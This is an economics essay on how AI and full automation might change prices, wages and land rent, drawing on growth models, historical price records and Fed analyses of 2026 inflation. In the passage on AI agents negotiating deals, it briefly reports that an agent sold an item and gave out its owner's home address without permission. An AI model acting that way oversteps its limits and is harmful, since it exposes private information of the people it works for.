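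Growth in real income means a fall in the basket's price relative to income, so we can convert these forecasts directly into price changes. At 2.5 percent growth, the basket's price relative to income halves in 28 years, and at 10 percent it halves in about seven.

Both simulations include a version in which people must always do 3 percent of the tasks. In that version, growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people get better at their work. With slow automation, this version looks the same as the fully automated one for the next 75 years, so several more decades of growth figures would not show which one the economy was heading for. The infinite income arises because the model has only two inputs, capital and labour. A real economy would first run short of energy, land or materials.

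### Whether full automation removes the weak links

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. It assumes that new ideas improve machines at every task by the same proportion. Coey argues that companies would instead direct their research at whichever task was holding them up, because improving that task would earn them the most. Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model, with their number depending on how much companies invest. These workers would relieve the scarcity of human labour that causes the model's slow growth.

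The blogger at Bayesian Investor argues more bluntly that the elasticity makes no difference once people no longer do the tasks that hold production back. He expects robots to do general-purpose work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to be growing by at least 30 percent a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will probably still do for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. The blogger thinks that within a few years AI will be better than people at whichever of those tasks growth depends on. He adds that the data behind their model end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from recent AI.

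This disagreement is largely about timing. Jones and Tonetti's model also predicts explosive growth once machines can do every task, so assuming full automation means assuming that human labour stops being a weak link. But the elasticity still matters after that. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the later weak links. If energy is hard to replace, a shortage of it raises prices just as a shortage of barbers does, which is what happened in the earlier example with a fixed energy supply. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out more generally that AI will not create more land or natural resources.

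Weak links also get more expensive until they are worth automating. Trammell and Korinek (2023) argue in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that if a machine could do a job at some cost, however high, rising wages will eventually make it profitable. Suppose a machine that does a nurse's work costs $200 an hour and a nurse earns $50. If pay grows 2 percent a year while the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper after 70 years. At 10 percent a year, it takes about 15. The Baumol effect therefore tends to end itself, as long as a machine could do the job.

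### A ceiling on the price of human work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, works out where this process leads. He assumes that computers, with robots where needed, can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Even then, using machines may not always be worthwhile.

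Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand as the economy grows, or its price will rise without limit. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at the same level as the economy grows and still not become extremely expensive. He suggests that this might include hospitality, crafts and the work of academic economists.

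Restrepo proves that machines eventually do at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. A fixed number of people cannot keep up with a growing economy's need for such work. If only people did it, its price would rise until using compute for it became worthwhile. This is a problem for the common argument that people would keep the jobs in which machines outperform them least, just as countries specialise in trade.

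An invented economy shows what happens to prices. Its output is the square root of the product of two kinds of work, thinking and care, so the elasticity of substitution between them is one. A unit of compute does one unit of thinking. An hour of care takes either one hour of a person's time or 100 units of compute, and people have 100 hours available in total. The last column assumes instead that no amount of compute can provide care.

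| Units of compute | Output | Price of an hour of human care, in units of output | People's share of income | Price of the hour if machines can never do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 1.6 | 50% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 5 | 9% | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,500 | 5 | 1% | 50 |

In the first three rows, the price of care rises as Baumol predicted. There, the 100 units of compute needed to replace an hour of a carer's time are worth more when used for thinking. Once there are 10,000 units of compute, 100 of them cost the same as an hour of a carer's time. From then on, any carer who charged more than 5 an hour would lose the work to a machine.

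The formula for output changes at that point. Before it, output is √(compute × hours of care), which is multiplicative, so more compute makes each carer more valuable. Afterwards,

$$\text{output} = 0.05 \times (\text{compute} + 100 \times \text{hours of human work})$$

Now the two are added together. An extra hour of human work frees 100 units of compute for other uses, and those units are worth 5 units of output no matter how much compute there already is. Restrepo shows that the same holds for any production process with constant returns to scale, and that wages approach the value of the compute that could replace the worker.

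This puts a ceiling on the prices of human services. Under Baumol's argument, the price of a haircut can rise forever relative to other goods, but under Restrepo's it can rise only to the cost of an equally good haircut by machine, even if machines never cut hair. Supplementary work that no machine does sells for less than it would cost to have a machine do it, because otherwise someone would have automated it.

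The ceiling could be low. Suppose a chip could do an hour of a tutor's work in an hour. If chips were plentiful enough to rent at cost, $1.78 an hour, a human tutor could charge no more than that to pupils who had no preference for a human teacher. While chips were still scarce and rented for $30 an hour, the tutor could charge $30. Better software also lowers the ceiling. If care took 10 units of compute instead of 100, the ceiling in the example would fall from 5 to 1.6.

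People would still do useful work, but their share of income would keep shrinking. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second, while all the world's computers perform about 10²¹. Eight billion brains therefore have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of today's computers. If AI needed as much computation as a brain does, and computing capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, computers would catch up in about 9 to 13 years, and human capacity would be a small fraction of the total soon after.

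Restrepo expects average wages to be higher than before such AI existed, so human services would cost more relative to other goods than they do now. Trammell and Korinek show how the opposite could happen. Most workers use equipment, and if robots become productive enough, investors may buy robots instead, leaving workers with less equipment. In their example, if a third of the income in the industries that employ people goes to the owners of equipment, making robots four times as productive halves wages, unless workers' own productivity also rises.

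### Objections to the ceiling

Neil Thompson, Danial Lashkari and Omeed Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, point out that his production process uses only labour and compute. For his results to hold, AI would also have to replace materials, space and energy. Otherwise the ceiling on the price of a haircut rises with the price of whatever scarce inputs the robot barber needs, and income shifts to the owners of those inputs.

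Thompson and colleagues also question the assumption that people buy the same mix of things however rich they get. They cite evidence that richer people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment. Income elasticity measures how spending on a good responds to income, and it is above one if the good takes a growing share of spending as people get richer. If those services also turned out to be slow to automate, they would take a growing share of spending even if their prices stopped rising.

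A further objection is that compute may not keep growing fast enough. Performance per dollar of ordinary microprocessors improved 48 percent a year between 1994 and 2004, but only 8 percent a year between 2008 and 2013. This worry has weakened, because Epoch AI estimates that the figure for AI chips has been 49 percent a year since 2023. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of jobs that computer vision could already do. It found that people would remain cheaper in many of those jobs for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. The cost of AI answers has lately fallen about 13-fold a year, but this excludes the cost of fitting a system into a particular workplace.

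*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) drops the assumption that machines can do everything. Moravec's paradox is that chess and mathematics are easier for computers than seeing, walking and handling objects, which people do without effort. If machines could not do some essential physical task at any finite cost, the last column of the table would apply. The price of care would rise tenfold each time compute increased 100-fold, and people would keep half of all income indefinitely. With an elasticity below one, their share would climb towards 100 percent, and output would hit a limit, as in the economy of shoes and haircuts.

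Bara gives a numerical example in which cognitive work is automated after about 12 years and physical work after 92. The 92-year figure is partly due to a unit error: he sets the world's AI capacity at 10²² calculations a year, but the estimate he cites is 10²² a second. Correcting this and keeping his other assumptions shortens the wait for physical work to about six years. He also assumes a workforce of only half a million people, and a larger one would lengthen the wait again, so the example is a poor guide to dates.

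Bara's stronger result, that people keep a permanent share of income, holds only if some physical task would be infinitely costly to automate. That seems unlikely for ordinary work. An electrician rewires old buildings with a brain that runs on about 20 watts, so no law of physics rules out a machine that could do the same job at a finite cost, even if nobody builds a good one for a long time.

Thompson and colleagues raise sport as the exception. Spectators pay to see people compete, so more compute does not help a machine do the athletes' job. They argue that the economy could still grow, because it does not need more athletes to produce more of everything else. But no machine-made substitute would hold down the price of a ticket to see a human champion.

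## What past productivity booms did to prices

Machines took over most of the work of spinning yarn, making light and doing arithmetic, and records for all three go back far enough to show how their prices changed. A dollar in 1800 bought far more than a dollar does now, so economists often state old prices as the hours of work needed to buy something, as Pooley and Tupy did for metals.

### Prices in hours of work

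Nordhaus (1996), an economist at Yale, estimated how much light people got from wood fires, candles, lamps and bulbs, and how long they had to work for 1,000 lumen-hours. That is about the light an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour and a quarter. Human Progress, a Cato Institute website, reports his figures. Paleolithic people worked 58 hours for that much light, mostly gathering wood. In 1800 it took 5.4 hours, in 1900 about 13 minutes, and in 1992 less than half a second.

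Light comes closer than almost anything else to costing only the energy it uses. The compact fluorescent bulbs of 1992 gave 68 lumens per watt, so 1,000 lumen-hours took about 15 watt-hours. At the 8 cents per kWh that American households paid, that electricity cost 0.12 cents, which an average worker earned in about half a second. But the bulb cost around $15 and lasted about 10,000 hours, so it added roughly another 0.12 cents to the cost of the same amount of light.

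Better bulbs explain only part of the fall in the price of light. Between 1900 and 1992, light became about 1,800 times cheaper in hours of work, but bulbs became at most 26 times as efficient, even measured from the first electric bulbs of 1883, which gave 2.6 lumens per watt. Electricity must therefore have become at least 70 times cheaper in hours of work.

Few other goods match that record. J. Bradford DeLong, an economic historian at Berkeley, compared prices in the 1895 Montgomery Ward mail-order catalogue with those of 2000 in *Cornucopia* (2000). Michael Cox and Richard Alm of the Dallas Fed made a similar comparison in *Time Well Spent* (1997). The table combines their figures with Nordhaus's. The wage series differ a little, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

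| Good | Work needed, early year | Work needed, late year | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light, 1,000 lumen-hours | 5.4 hours (1800) | 0.4 seconds (1992) | 45,000 |
| Electricity, 100 kWh | 107 hours (1900) | 38 minutes (1997) | 170 |
| One-speed bicycle | 260 hours (1895) | 7.2 hours (2000) | 36 |
| Dinner set, 100 pieces | 44 hours (1895) | 3.6 hours (2000) | 12 |
| Chicken, three pounds | 2 hours 37 minutes (1919) | 14 minutes (1997) | 11 |
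| Milk, half a gallon | 39 minutes (1919) | 7 minutes (1997) | 6 |
| Steinway piano | 2,400 hours (1895) | 1,108 hours (2000) | 2.2 |
| New house, per square foot | 7.8 hours (1920) | 5.6 hours (1996) | 1.4 |
| Sterling silver teaspoons | 26 hours (1895) | 34 hours (2000) | 0.8 |

The piano got cheaper to make, but far more slowly than the bicycle, so a Steinway cost as much as nine bicycles in 1895 and as much as 154 in 2000. This is an example of the Baumol effect. Similarly, a haircut that always takes half an hour, from a barber on the average wage, would always cost about half an hour of work. Of the items compared, only the teaspoons cost more work than they used to.

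More recent figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics show the same spread. Between January 2000 and mid-2022, hourly wages in the United States roughly doubled. The official price of televisions fell by 97 percent, while college tuition rose by about 180 percent and hospital services by about 220 percent. Paying for tuition therefore took about 40 percent more hours of work, and paying for hospital care took about 60 percent more.

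As food and clothing became cheaper, Americans spent a smaller share of their money on them. According to the BLS, food took 42.5 percent of an average family's spending in 1901 and clothing another 14 percent. A century later the two together took about 17 percent, and housing had risen from 23 to 33 percent. Part of this shift happened because people got richer, and richer people do not eat much more, so it does not cleanly measure how easily one good replaces another. But an elasticity of substitution below one would produce this pattern.

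The price of computing has fallen even faster than the price of light. In a 2007 study, Nordhaus estimated that computing had improved on calculation by hand by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard he used. Yet, as Conversable Economist points out, income per person in the United States kept growing at about 2 percent a year, as it had since 1870, while desktop computers became about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s.

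The fastest productivity gains also slowed. According to the BLS, American computer makers raised their output per unit of combined inputs by 20.2 percent a year from 1992 to 2004, but by only 6.1 percent a year from 2004 to 2016. For makers of semiconductors and electronic components, the rate dropped from 17.8 percent to 1.3 percent.

Some of the slowdown may be measurement error, because price indexes for computers, like those for AI models, can miss gains in quality. In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2026) compared the government's consumer price indexes with its producer and import price indexes. In fast-changing industries the consumer indexes showed less inflation, which suggests that the others miss improvements in quality. Nordhaus found a much larger error in the price of light. Conventional indexes had overstated its rise since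 1800 by a factor of about a thousand, mainly because they tracked the prices of candles, gas and electricity rather than the price of the light these produced.

### What remained of the price of cotton yarn

Cotton spinning was the first industry that machines transformed, and its records show what happened to each part of the price of yarn. Thomas Ellison, a Liverpool cotton broker, published them in *The Cotton Trade of Great Britain* (1886). The figures are in old pence (12 to the shilling) per pound weight of medium-quality yarn.

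| Year | Raw cotton | Labour and capital for spinning | Price of yarn | Raw cotton's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1779 | 24 | 168 | 192 | 13% |
| 1812 | 18 | 12 | 30 | 60% |
| 1830 | 7.75 | 6.75 | 14.5 | 53% |
| 1882 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 10.5 | 68% |

In 1779 a pound of this cotton yarn cost an English labourer about ten days' pay, and in 1830 about half a day's. Between 1779 and 1882, mills cut the cost of spinning by 98 percent, and the price of the yarn fell by 95 percent. Most of both declines came by 1812. After that, raw cotton made up the larger part of the price, and by 1882 the yarn would have been only a third cheaper even if spinning had been free.

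Cotton yarn fits the broad claim about energy, with raw cotton in place of energy. Machines removed nearly all of the cost of spinning, and the price of yarn settled near the cost of the raw cotton. But raw cotton also became cheaper, because planters in the American South kept expanding onto new land, with enslaved people doing the work until the 1860s. If the land had run out, the mills' growing demand would have pushed up the price of raw cotton, and landowners would have received part of what the spinners saved.

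### How much of a gain reaches buyers

A company that halves its costs can cut its price, raise its workers' pay or keep the savings as profit. In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested which of these happens, using US industry accounts from 1948 to 2001. He found that faster productivity growth in an industry went with slower price growth, almost one for one. If productivity grew 3 percentage points a year faster in one industry than in another, the first industry's price would rise about 3 points a year more slowly, and after 50 years its relative price would be less than a quarter of what it had been.

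Pay in the fast-improving industries grew hardly any faster than elsewhere, because employers could replace workers with people from other industries at the going wage. Owners did not keep much of the gains either. In a 2004 paper, Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, and that nearly all the rest went to consumers.

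These averages cover half a century, in which rivals usually had time to copy an innovation. They are less informative about the first few years after an innovation, when a company may have no rivals, or about industries where one firm keeps its lead for decades. For shorter periods, the St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that producer price inflation in industries with unusually strong productivity growth fell relative to that in other industries. Some of these booms coincided with new technologies.

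A productivity gain can also benefit buyers by preventing a price rise. According to Reuters' *Boston Fed paper says strong productivity blunted tariff inflation impact* (2026), industries whose costs rose because of tariffs in 2025 also raised output per hour faster, mainly by producing as much as before with fewer hours of work. After accounting for both the higher costs and the productivity gains, the Boston Fed researchers estimated that tariffs had added 0.5 percentage points to consumer prices excluding food and energy. Research at the New York Fed found that companies had passed tariffs on strongly to consumers, so it is disputed how much productivity limited the price increases.

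Gains also accumulate along supply chains. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, measured this with data on 35 industries in each of 40 countries, 1,400 industries in all. They measured every price relative to the country's average wage, so their price falls are falls in hours of work. For industry *i*, they split the yearly change in price into two parts:

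$$r_i = -\gamma_i + \sum_j a_{ji}\,r_j$$

$r_i$ is the rate at which industry *i*'s price changes, $\gamma_i$ is the industry's own productivity growth, and $a_{ji}$ is the share of its spending that goes to supplier *j*. The sum is the part of the price change that comes from its suppliers' prices.

On average, an industry's own improvements lowered its prices by 1.06 percent a year, and cheaper inputs lowered them by another 1.65 percent. Cheaper inputs had the larger effect in 64 percent of industries. In China, the price of electrical and optical equipment fell about 10 percent a year between 1995 and 2009, with cheaper inputs accounting for 6.2 percentage points of that. An industry's own improvements were still the better guide to whether its prices would fall faster than those of other industries, because they varied more from industry to industry.

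The total effect depends on how many stages a good passes through. If every industry improved by 1 percent a year, the price of good *i* would fall by $L_i$ percent a year, where

$$L_i = 1 + \sum_j a_{ji}\,L_j$$

In the invented bakery, every firm passed 42.5 percent of its receipts to suppliers, so *L* = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.425) = 1.74. A barbershop that spent only 10 percent of its receipts on supplies from such firms would have *L* = 1 + 0.1 × 1.74 = 1.17. McNerney and colleagues found that manufacturing generally has longer chains than services, because services pay more of their receipts directly to people. Besides slow improvement in the work itself, this is a second reason haircuts get cheaper more slowly than shoes.

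Removing wages would lengthen production chains. If every firm in an automated economy paid 90 percent of its receipts to other firms and 10 percent to landowners, *L* would be 10. An improvement of 1 percent a year in every industry would then lower prices by 10 percent a year relative to land. This is one of the better arguments for expecting very fast price falls under full automation, but it applies only to prices measured against the scarce input, here land, and gives no reason to expect land itself to become cheaper. The calculation also assumes that sellers charge no markup.

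### Relative prices and the price level

None of these studies shows that the average money price of everything falls when productivity rises. In the earlier example, when shoemakers became ten times as productive, shoes could fall to $2 or haircuts could rise to $200, depending on how much money people spend in total.

In most countries today, a central bank controls that total through the interest rate, and many central banks aim for prices to rise about 2 percent a year. If inflation drops below the target, the central bank lowers interest rates, people and firms borrow and spend more, and prices and wages rise faster. Suppose a fifth of all spending goes on goods that get 10 percent cheaper every year. For inflation to reach 2 percent overall, all other prices have to rise by 5 percent a year. If half of all spending went on the goods that were getting cheaper, other prices would have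 to rise by 14 percent a year.

The same reasoning applies when some goods get more expensive, as memory chips have. Wolman (2026) concludes in *Relative Price Shocks and Inflation*, a Richmond Fed Economic Brief, that a change in supply or demand for one category of goods can move inflation for a while, but the effect lasts only if monetary policy makes it last.

Before central banks worked this way, the money supply depended largely on gold. Under a gold standard, a government promises to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold, which limits how much currency it can safely issue. When output grew faster than the money supply, average prices fell without any official deciding that they should.

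### Three booms and three price levels

Output per hour in the United States grew by roughly 1.5 to 3 percent a year in each of the three booms that economists most often compare with AI. Average prices fell in the first, stayed flat in the second and rose slowly in the third. The rates in the table come from the official consumer price series and its historical extensions.

| Period | Consumer prices, average change a year | What limited the money supply |
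|---|---|---|
| 1873–1896 | −1.6% | Gold, which was scarce relative to output |
| 1896–1914 | +1.0% | Gold, after large new discoveries |
| 1922–1929 | +0.3% | Gold, with a central bank that offset some of its flows |
| 1995–2000 | +2.5% | A central bank that wanted low inflation |
| October 2021–October 2026 | +4.1% | A central bank with a 2 percent target |

Between 1873 and 1896, railways, steel mills and mechanised farms more than doubled American output, and several large countries adopted the gold standard at about the same time. Wholesale prices halved. The price of steel rails fell 77 percent, from about $120 a ton to $28. Part of that fall was general deflation, but rails also became roughly 55 percent cheaper relative to other goods.

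Deflation hurt people who owed money. Wheat fell from about $1.10 a bushel in the early 1870s to about 50 cents in the mid-1890s, so the amount a farmer had to sell to repay a $1,000 mortgage rose from about 900 bushels to 2,000. Farmers' anger made the gold standard the main issue of the 1896 presidential election. Wholesale prices then rose by more than 40 percent before the First World War, although technology kept improving, because miners opened rich gold deposits in South Africa and chemists found a way to extract gold from poor ore, which increased the money supply. This reversal is some of the clearest evidence that the price level depended on money, since nothing comparable happened to productivity.

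In the 1920s, factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, and manufacturing output per hour grew by more than 5 percent a year. Ford's Model T, which cost $850 in 1908, sold for under $300 by the middle of the decade. Average consumer prices, however, were only about 2 percent higher in 1929 than in 1922. The Federal Reserve received large inflows of gold but limited how much they expanded the money supply.

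Friedrich Hayek and some other economists thought that prices should have been allowed to fall, and that the credit which kept them level had fed the boom that ended in the crash of 1929. In *Less Than Zero* (1997), George Selgin argued for letting prices fall when productivity rises, because producers' costs fall too and so the lower prices do not squeeze them. That is true of producers whose productivity rose, but it does not help a debtor whose productivity stayed the same, such as a barber with a mortgage.

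The boom of the late 1990s came from computers and the internet. *How Does the FOMC Learn About Economic Revolutions?* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2011) reports that productivity grew 1.4 percent a year between 1973 and 1995. In 1995 the White House's economists projected growth of 1.2 percent a year up to 2002. By 2001 they had raised their estimate to 2.3 percent.

Before the statistics showed a productivity boom, Fed chair Alan Greenspan believed computers had expanded what the economy could produce. His view helped persuade the Fed to hold interest rates steady in 1996 while others called for an increase, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Guiding Monetary Policy during a Productivity Boom* (2026). Inflation excluding food and energy then fell from around 3 percent toward 2 percent.

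People who expect AI to lower inflation often cite this episode, but it only partly supports their view. Musalem (2026) points out in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, a speech he gave as president of the St. Louis Fed, that the Fed kept its interest rate above 5 percent while inflation fell, so the rate exceeded inflation by more than 3 points. A deep recession in Asia, growing world trade and shrinking government deficits, among other things, also held prices down.

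Anderson and Kliesen read the transcripts of the Fed's meetings and found that officials first welcomed the boom's faster productivity as extra supply. Later they worried about the demand it created, because companies were investing heavily and households were spending their stock market gains. The Fed raised rates in 1999 and 2000.

### Prices during the AI boom

Altman's prediction that AI would be "massively deflationary" has not come true so far. American consumer prices rose 22.0 percent in the five years to October 2026, according to BLS's *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*. The Fed prefers another index, which covers everything households consume. That index rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). Excluding food and energy, it rose 3.3 percent, the highest rate in three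 years.

Over the same period, productivity grew faster than it had before the pandemic. Output per hour rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Chicago Fed's *The AI Revolution and Monetary Policy* (2026) puts recent growth at about 2.5 percent a year, up from 1.1 percent before the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think that most of the pickup began before generative AI, so it is weak evidence about AI in either direction.

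The journalist Derek Thompson argued in an October 2026 essay, summarised in *AI was sold as a deflation machine* (Neely, 2026), that this gap explains much of the public's hostility to AI. In his account, the industry promised very cheap goods along with mass unemployment, but Americans have kept their jobs and watched prices rise as companies build data centres. Neely adds that the burdens of such a technology come first and fall on particular places, while the benefits come later and are spread thinly.

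Musalem's speech explains why demand can come before supply. Investors who expect AI to raise future profits bid up share prices today, and the shareholders spend some of their gains. Companies order chips, buildings and electricity years before the resulting software saves anyone work. Economists call this kind of expectation a news shock. The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* uses a standard model of the American economy to simulate one, in which people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. Inflation rises in the simulation, by an amount that depends heavily on the central bank's response.

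The effect on inflation also depends on how long people expect the gains to last. If productivity improves for only a year or two, the main effect is lower costs, so inflation falls. If people expect it to keep growing fast, they borrow and spend against their higher future incomes, and inflation can rise unless the central bank raises interest rates. Dawn's *Rising productivity could fuel inflation* (2026) reported that Austan Goolsbee, president of the Chicago Fed, made the same point in May 2026. Kevin Warsh, who was then about to become chair of the Fed, had argued that AI would lower inflation. By August, according to Klein (2026), Warsh was describing "a race" between efficiency gains and business spending that, in Klein's words, had raised prices "of everything from land to laptops".

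The AI boom has added less to demand than many people assume, according to available estimates. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, ran the Fed's main economic model with and without the boom. Data centres alone had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent, because most of their equipment is imported. Data centres and higher share prices together had raised GDP by about 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. By economists' usual rules of thumb, a fall in unemployment that small adds perhaps 0.1 percentage points to inflation. Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, sees only small and debatable signs that AI has increased supply.

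O'Trakoun (2026) notes in *AI's Imprint on Prices and Inflation* that the rest of AI's effect comes from particular products in short supply and shows up mostly in the prices businesses pay, because they do most of the buying. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Investment Boom Expanded U.S. Productive Capacity?* finds that factories have added capacity almost entirely in computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, which make up about 3 percent of American manufacturing output. Capacity in the rest of manufacturing is still below its pre-pandemic level. Where data centres compete for American supplies, the competition has so far led to higher prices and more imports.

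AI is probably not the main cause of the inflation of 2026. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, attributed July's high rate to energy and to goods other than food and energy. The war in Iran had raised oil prices, and tariffs had raised the cost of many goods. Consumer prices rose 0.6 percent in September, mostly because of fuel, and 0.4 percent in October, according to Cameron (2026), in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*. Inflation could have been much the same without any data centres, so Thompson's contrast between promise and experience is better evidence about politics than about AI's effect on costs.

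Jeremy Siegel, an emeritus professor of finance at the Wharton School, expects AI to lower prices for a different reason. In Pringle (2026), *AI may prove disinflationary because agents can negotiate contracts and deals*, he argues that banks, insurers and phone companies can overcharge existing customers because switching is a nuisance. An AI agent that compared offers, bargained and switched for its owner would remove that obstacle. Siegel had predicted that the internet would do this, and he now calls the results mixed, because people still had to do the switching themselves.

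This would lower markups but not production costs, so it could lower the price level only once. If agents cut prices by 20 percent on purchases that make up a tenth of household spending, average prices would be 2 percent lower. Spread over four years, that would lower inflation by half a percentage point a year, and then the effect would stop. Agents also make mistakes. One working for Meta's Muse service in Toronto sold an item for its owner and gave out the owner's home address without permission.

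Central bankers have mostly decided not to count on a productivity boom to lower prices. The Fed raised its interest rate in September 2026, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and investors expected another increase in December. The new rate is about half a percentage point above inflation excluding food and energy, compared with more than 3 points in the late 1990s. In early 2026, Musalem's staff estimated a 25 percent chance that the economy had entered a period of high productivity growth. He would lower rates if there were clear evidence of this, but he thinks it is risky to accept inflation now in the hope of cheaper goods later.

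Full automation would make the same choice much larger. If people expected growth of 30 percent a year, Ramsey's saving rule would give an inflation-adjusted interest rate of about 31 percent. A central bank that kept its rate at 4 percent would encourage people to borrow against their higher future incomes, and prices could rise for years while the robots were still being built. If it instead held inflation at 2 percent throughout the expansion, average money incomes would have to rise by about 32 percent a year. A typical basket of goods would never get cheaper in dollars. People would benefit only through higher incomes, so anyone living on a fixed number of dollars would not benefit.

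## Land and location

Yarn became cheap in the nineteenth century partly because cotton planters could keep moving onto new land. In *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo explained what happens when good land runs out.

In a hypothetical valley, three fields each cost $600 a year to farm but yield 100, 80 and 60 bushels of wheat.

| Wheat people want | Fields in use | Price of a bushel | Total rent |
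|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bushels | The best | $6.00 | $0 |
| 180 bushels | The best two | $7.50 | $150 |
| 240 bushels | All three | $10.00 | $600 |

Suppose three fields each cost $600 to farm and yield 100, 80 and 60 bushels of wheat. If people want 240 bushels, farmers must use all three, and the price has to cover the cost of farming the worst one, because otherwise nobody would farm it. That price is $600 ÷ 60, or $10 a bushel. At $10 the best field brings in $1,000, and farmers who compete for it will pay its owner the extra $400. The owner of the middle field gets $200. Ricardo concluded that "a rent is paid because corn is high", and that rent does not make food expensive.

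In this theory, better farming raises rent only if people also want more food. Suppose new methods raise every field's yield by half while people still want 240 bushels. The best two fields can now supply all of it, so the price falls to $5 and total rent falls from $600 to $150.

Full automation would mainly make the work cheaper. If robots cut the cost of farming each field from $600 to $60, wheat would cost $1 a bushel and total rent would fall to $60. That rent would still buy 60 bushels, a quarter of the harvest, as before. Landowners' share would grow only if demand for what the land produces increased.

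### Farmland, city land and sites for machines

Farmland is the easiest kind of land to replace. Farmers worldwide harvest about three times as much grain per hectare as they did in 1961, and ships can carry food from wherever it grows best.

City land is valuable mainly because of what is nearby. Suppose everyone in a city commutes to the centre, and each kilometre of distance costs a household $500 a year in time and travel. The city ends 30 kilometres out, where land is almost free. A household would pay up to $15,000 a year more for a plot in the centre than for one at the edge, so competition pushes the central rent to about that amount.

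If self-driving cars let people work or sleep on the way, a kilometre might cost only $200 a year, and the central rent would fall to $6,000. Households might then choose plots twice as large, which would extend the city to about 42 kilometres and raise the central rent back to about $8,500. Under full automation nobody would commute to a job, but people would still pay to live near friends, a good school or the sea.

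Cities have made some landowners very rich. In a 2014 World Economic Forum article, *The surprising link between technology and the price of land*, Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator, notes that two of the country's five richest families were those of a duke and an earl. Their ancestors owned the fields that London spread over in the nineteenth century.

Sites for solar farms and robot factories are much easier to find. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives the price of pasture in Montana as about $920 an acre, or 23 cents a square metre. At 5 percent interest, a square metre costs a little over one cent a year. A solar farm there might produce 88 kWh a year per square metre, so the land adds about 0.013 cents to the cost of each kWh. Solar power costs a little over 4 cents per kWh, so pasture would have to become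 30 times more expensive to raise the price of the power by a tenth.

Sites near existing power lines are already scarce. Data-centre developers have paid more than $2 million an acre in northern Virginia, over 2,000 times the price of Montana pasture. They are paying mostly for the electricity supply and fibre-optic cables, which robots could also build elsewhere if construction were permitted.

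### When automation raises land rent

In the first section's example of two households, cheaper goods raised rent for the one that wanted no more goods than before, but not for the one that bought ten times as many. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026) gives a general rule for when rent rises. The paper is theoretical, and Song used AI heavily for the derivations, simulations and drafting. The proofs still need a final check by a person, according to its AI-use statement, but the main result is short enough to verify by hand.

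People in the model buy automated goods, rent a fixed supply of land, and use other resources directly. These other resources also go into making automated goods. Electricity, for example, can heat a home or run a factory. Let *M* be the total amount of these resources and *qX* the amount that goes into automated goods, which equals what people spend on those goods. People use the remaining *M* − *qX* directly.

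The key assumption is that people divide the rest of their spending between land and other resources in fixed proportions, *β* to *γ*. Total land rent is therefore

$$\text{rent} = \frac{\beta}{\gamma}\,(M - qX)$$

Suppose there are 100 units of resources and the two weights are equal. If people spend 60 on automated goods, they use 40 directly and also spend 40 on land.

| Spending on automated goods | Resources used directly | Land rent | Land's share of all spending |
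|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 29% |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 47% |
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 17% |

Each row adds up to more than 100 because rent uses up no resources. Tenants pay it to landowners, who then spend it.

Suppose people have 100 to spend, and they spend 60 on goods and 40 on rent. If automation makes goods so cheap that people spend only 10 on them, 90 is left for rent, which more than doubles. But if cheaper goods lead people to buy so many more that spending on them rises to 80, only 20 is left and rent halves. The price of goods could fall by the same percentage in both cases, so we can't predict what will happen to rent from that fall alone.

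The effect of automation on rent depends on how quickly extra goods lose value. Suppose people get ten times as many automated goods. If one more unit is then worth less than a tenth of what it was before, people spend less on these goods in total, and rent rises. If it is worth exactly a tenth, rent stays the same, and if it is worth more, rent falls. Automation therefore raises rent when the price elasticity of demand for automated goods is below one.

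In the next table, machines become 100 times as productive, and people have the preferences from one of Song's simulations, with 10 units of resources per person and equal weights.

| Fall in the value of one more unit when people have ten times as many | Spending on automated goods, before and after | Land rent, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8.2 → 9.7 | 1.8 → 0.3 |
| 10-fold | 6.7 → 6.7 | 3.3 → 3.3 |
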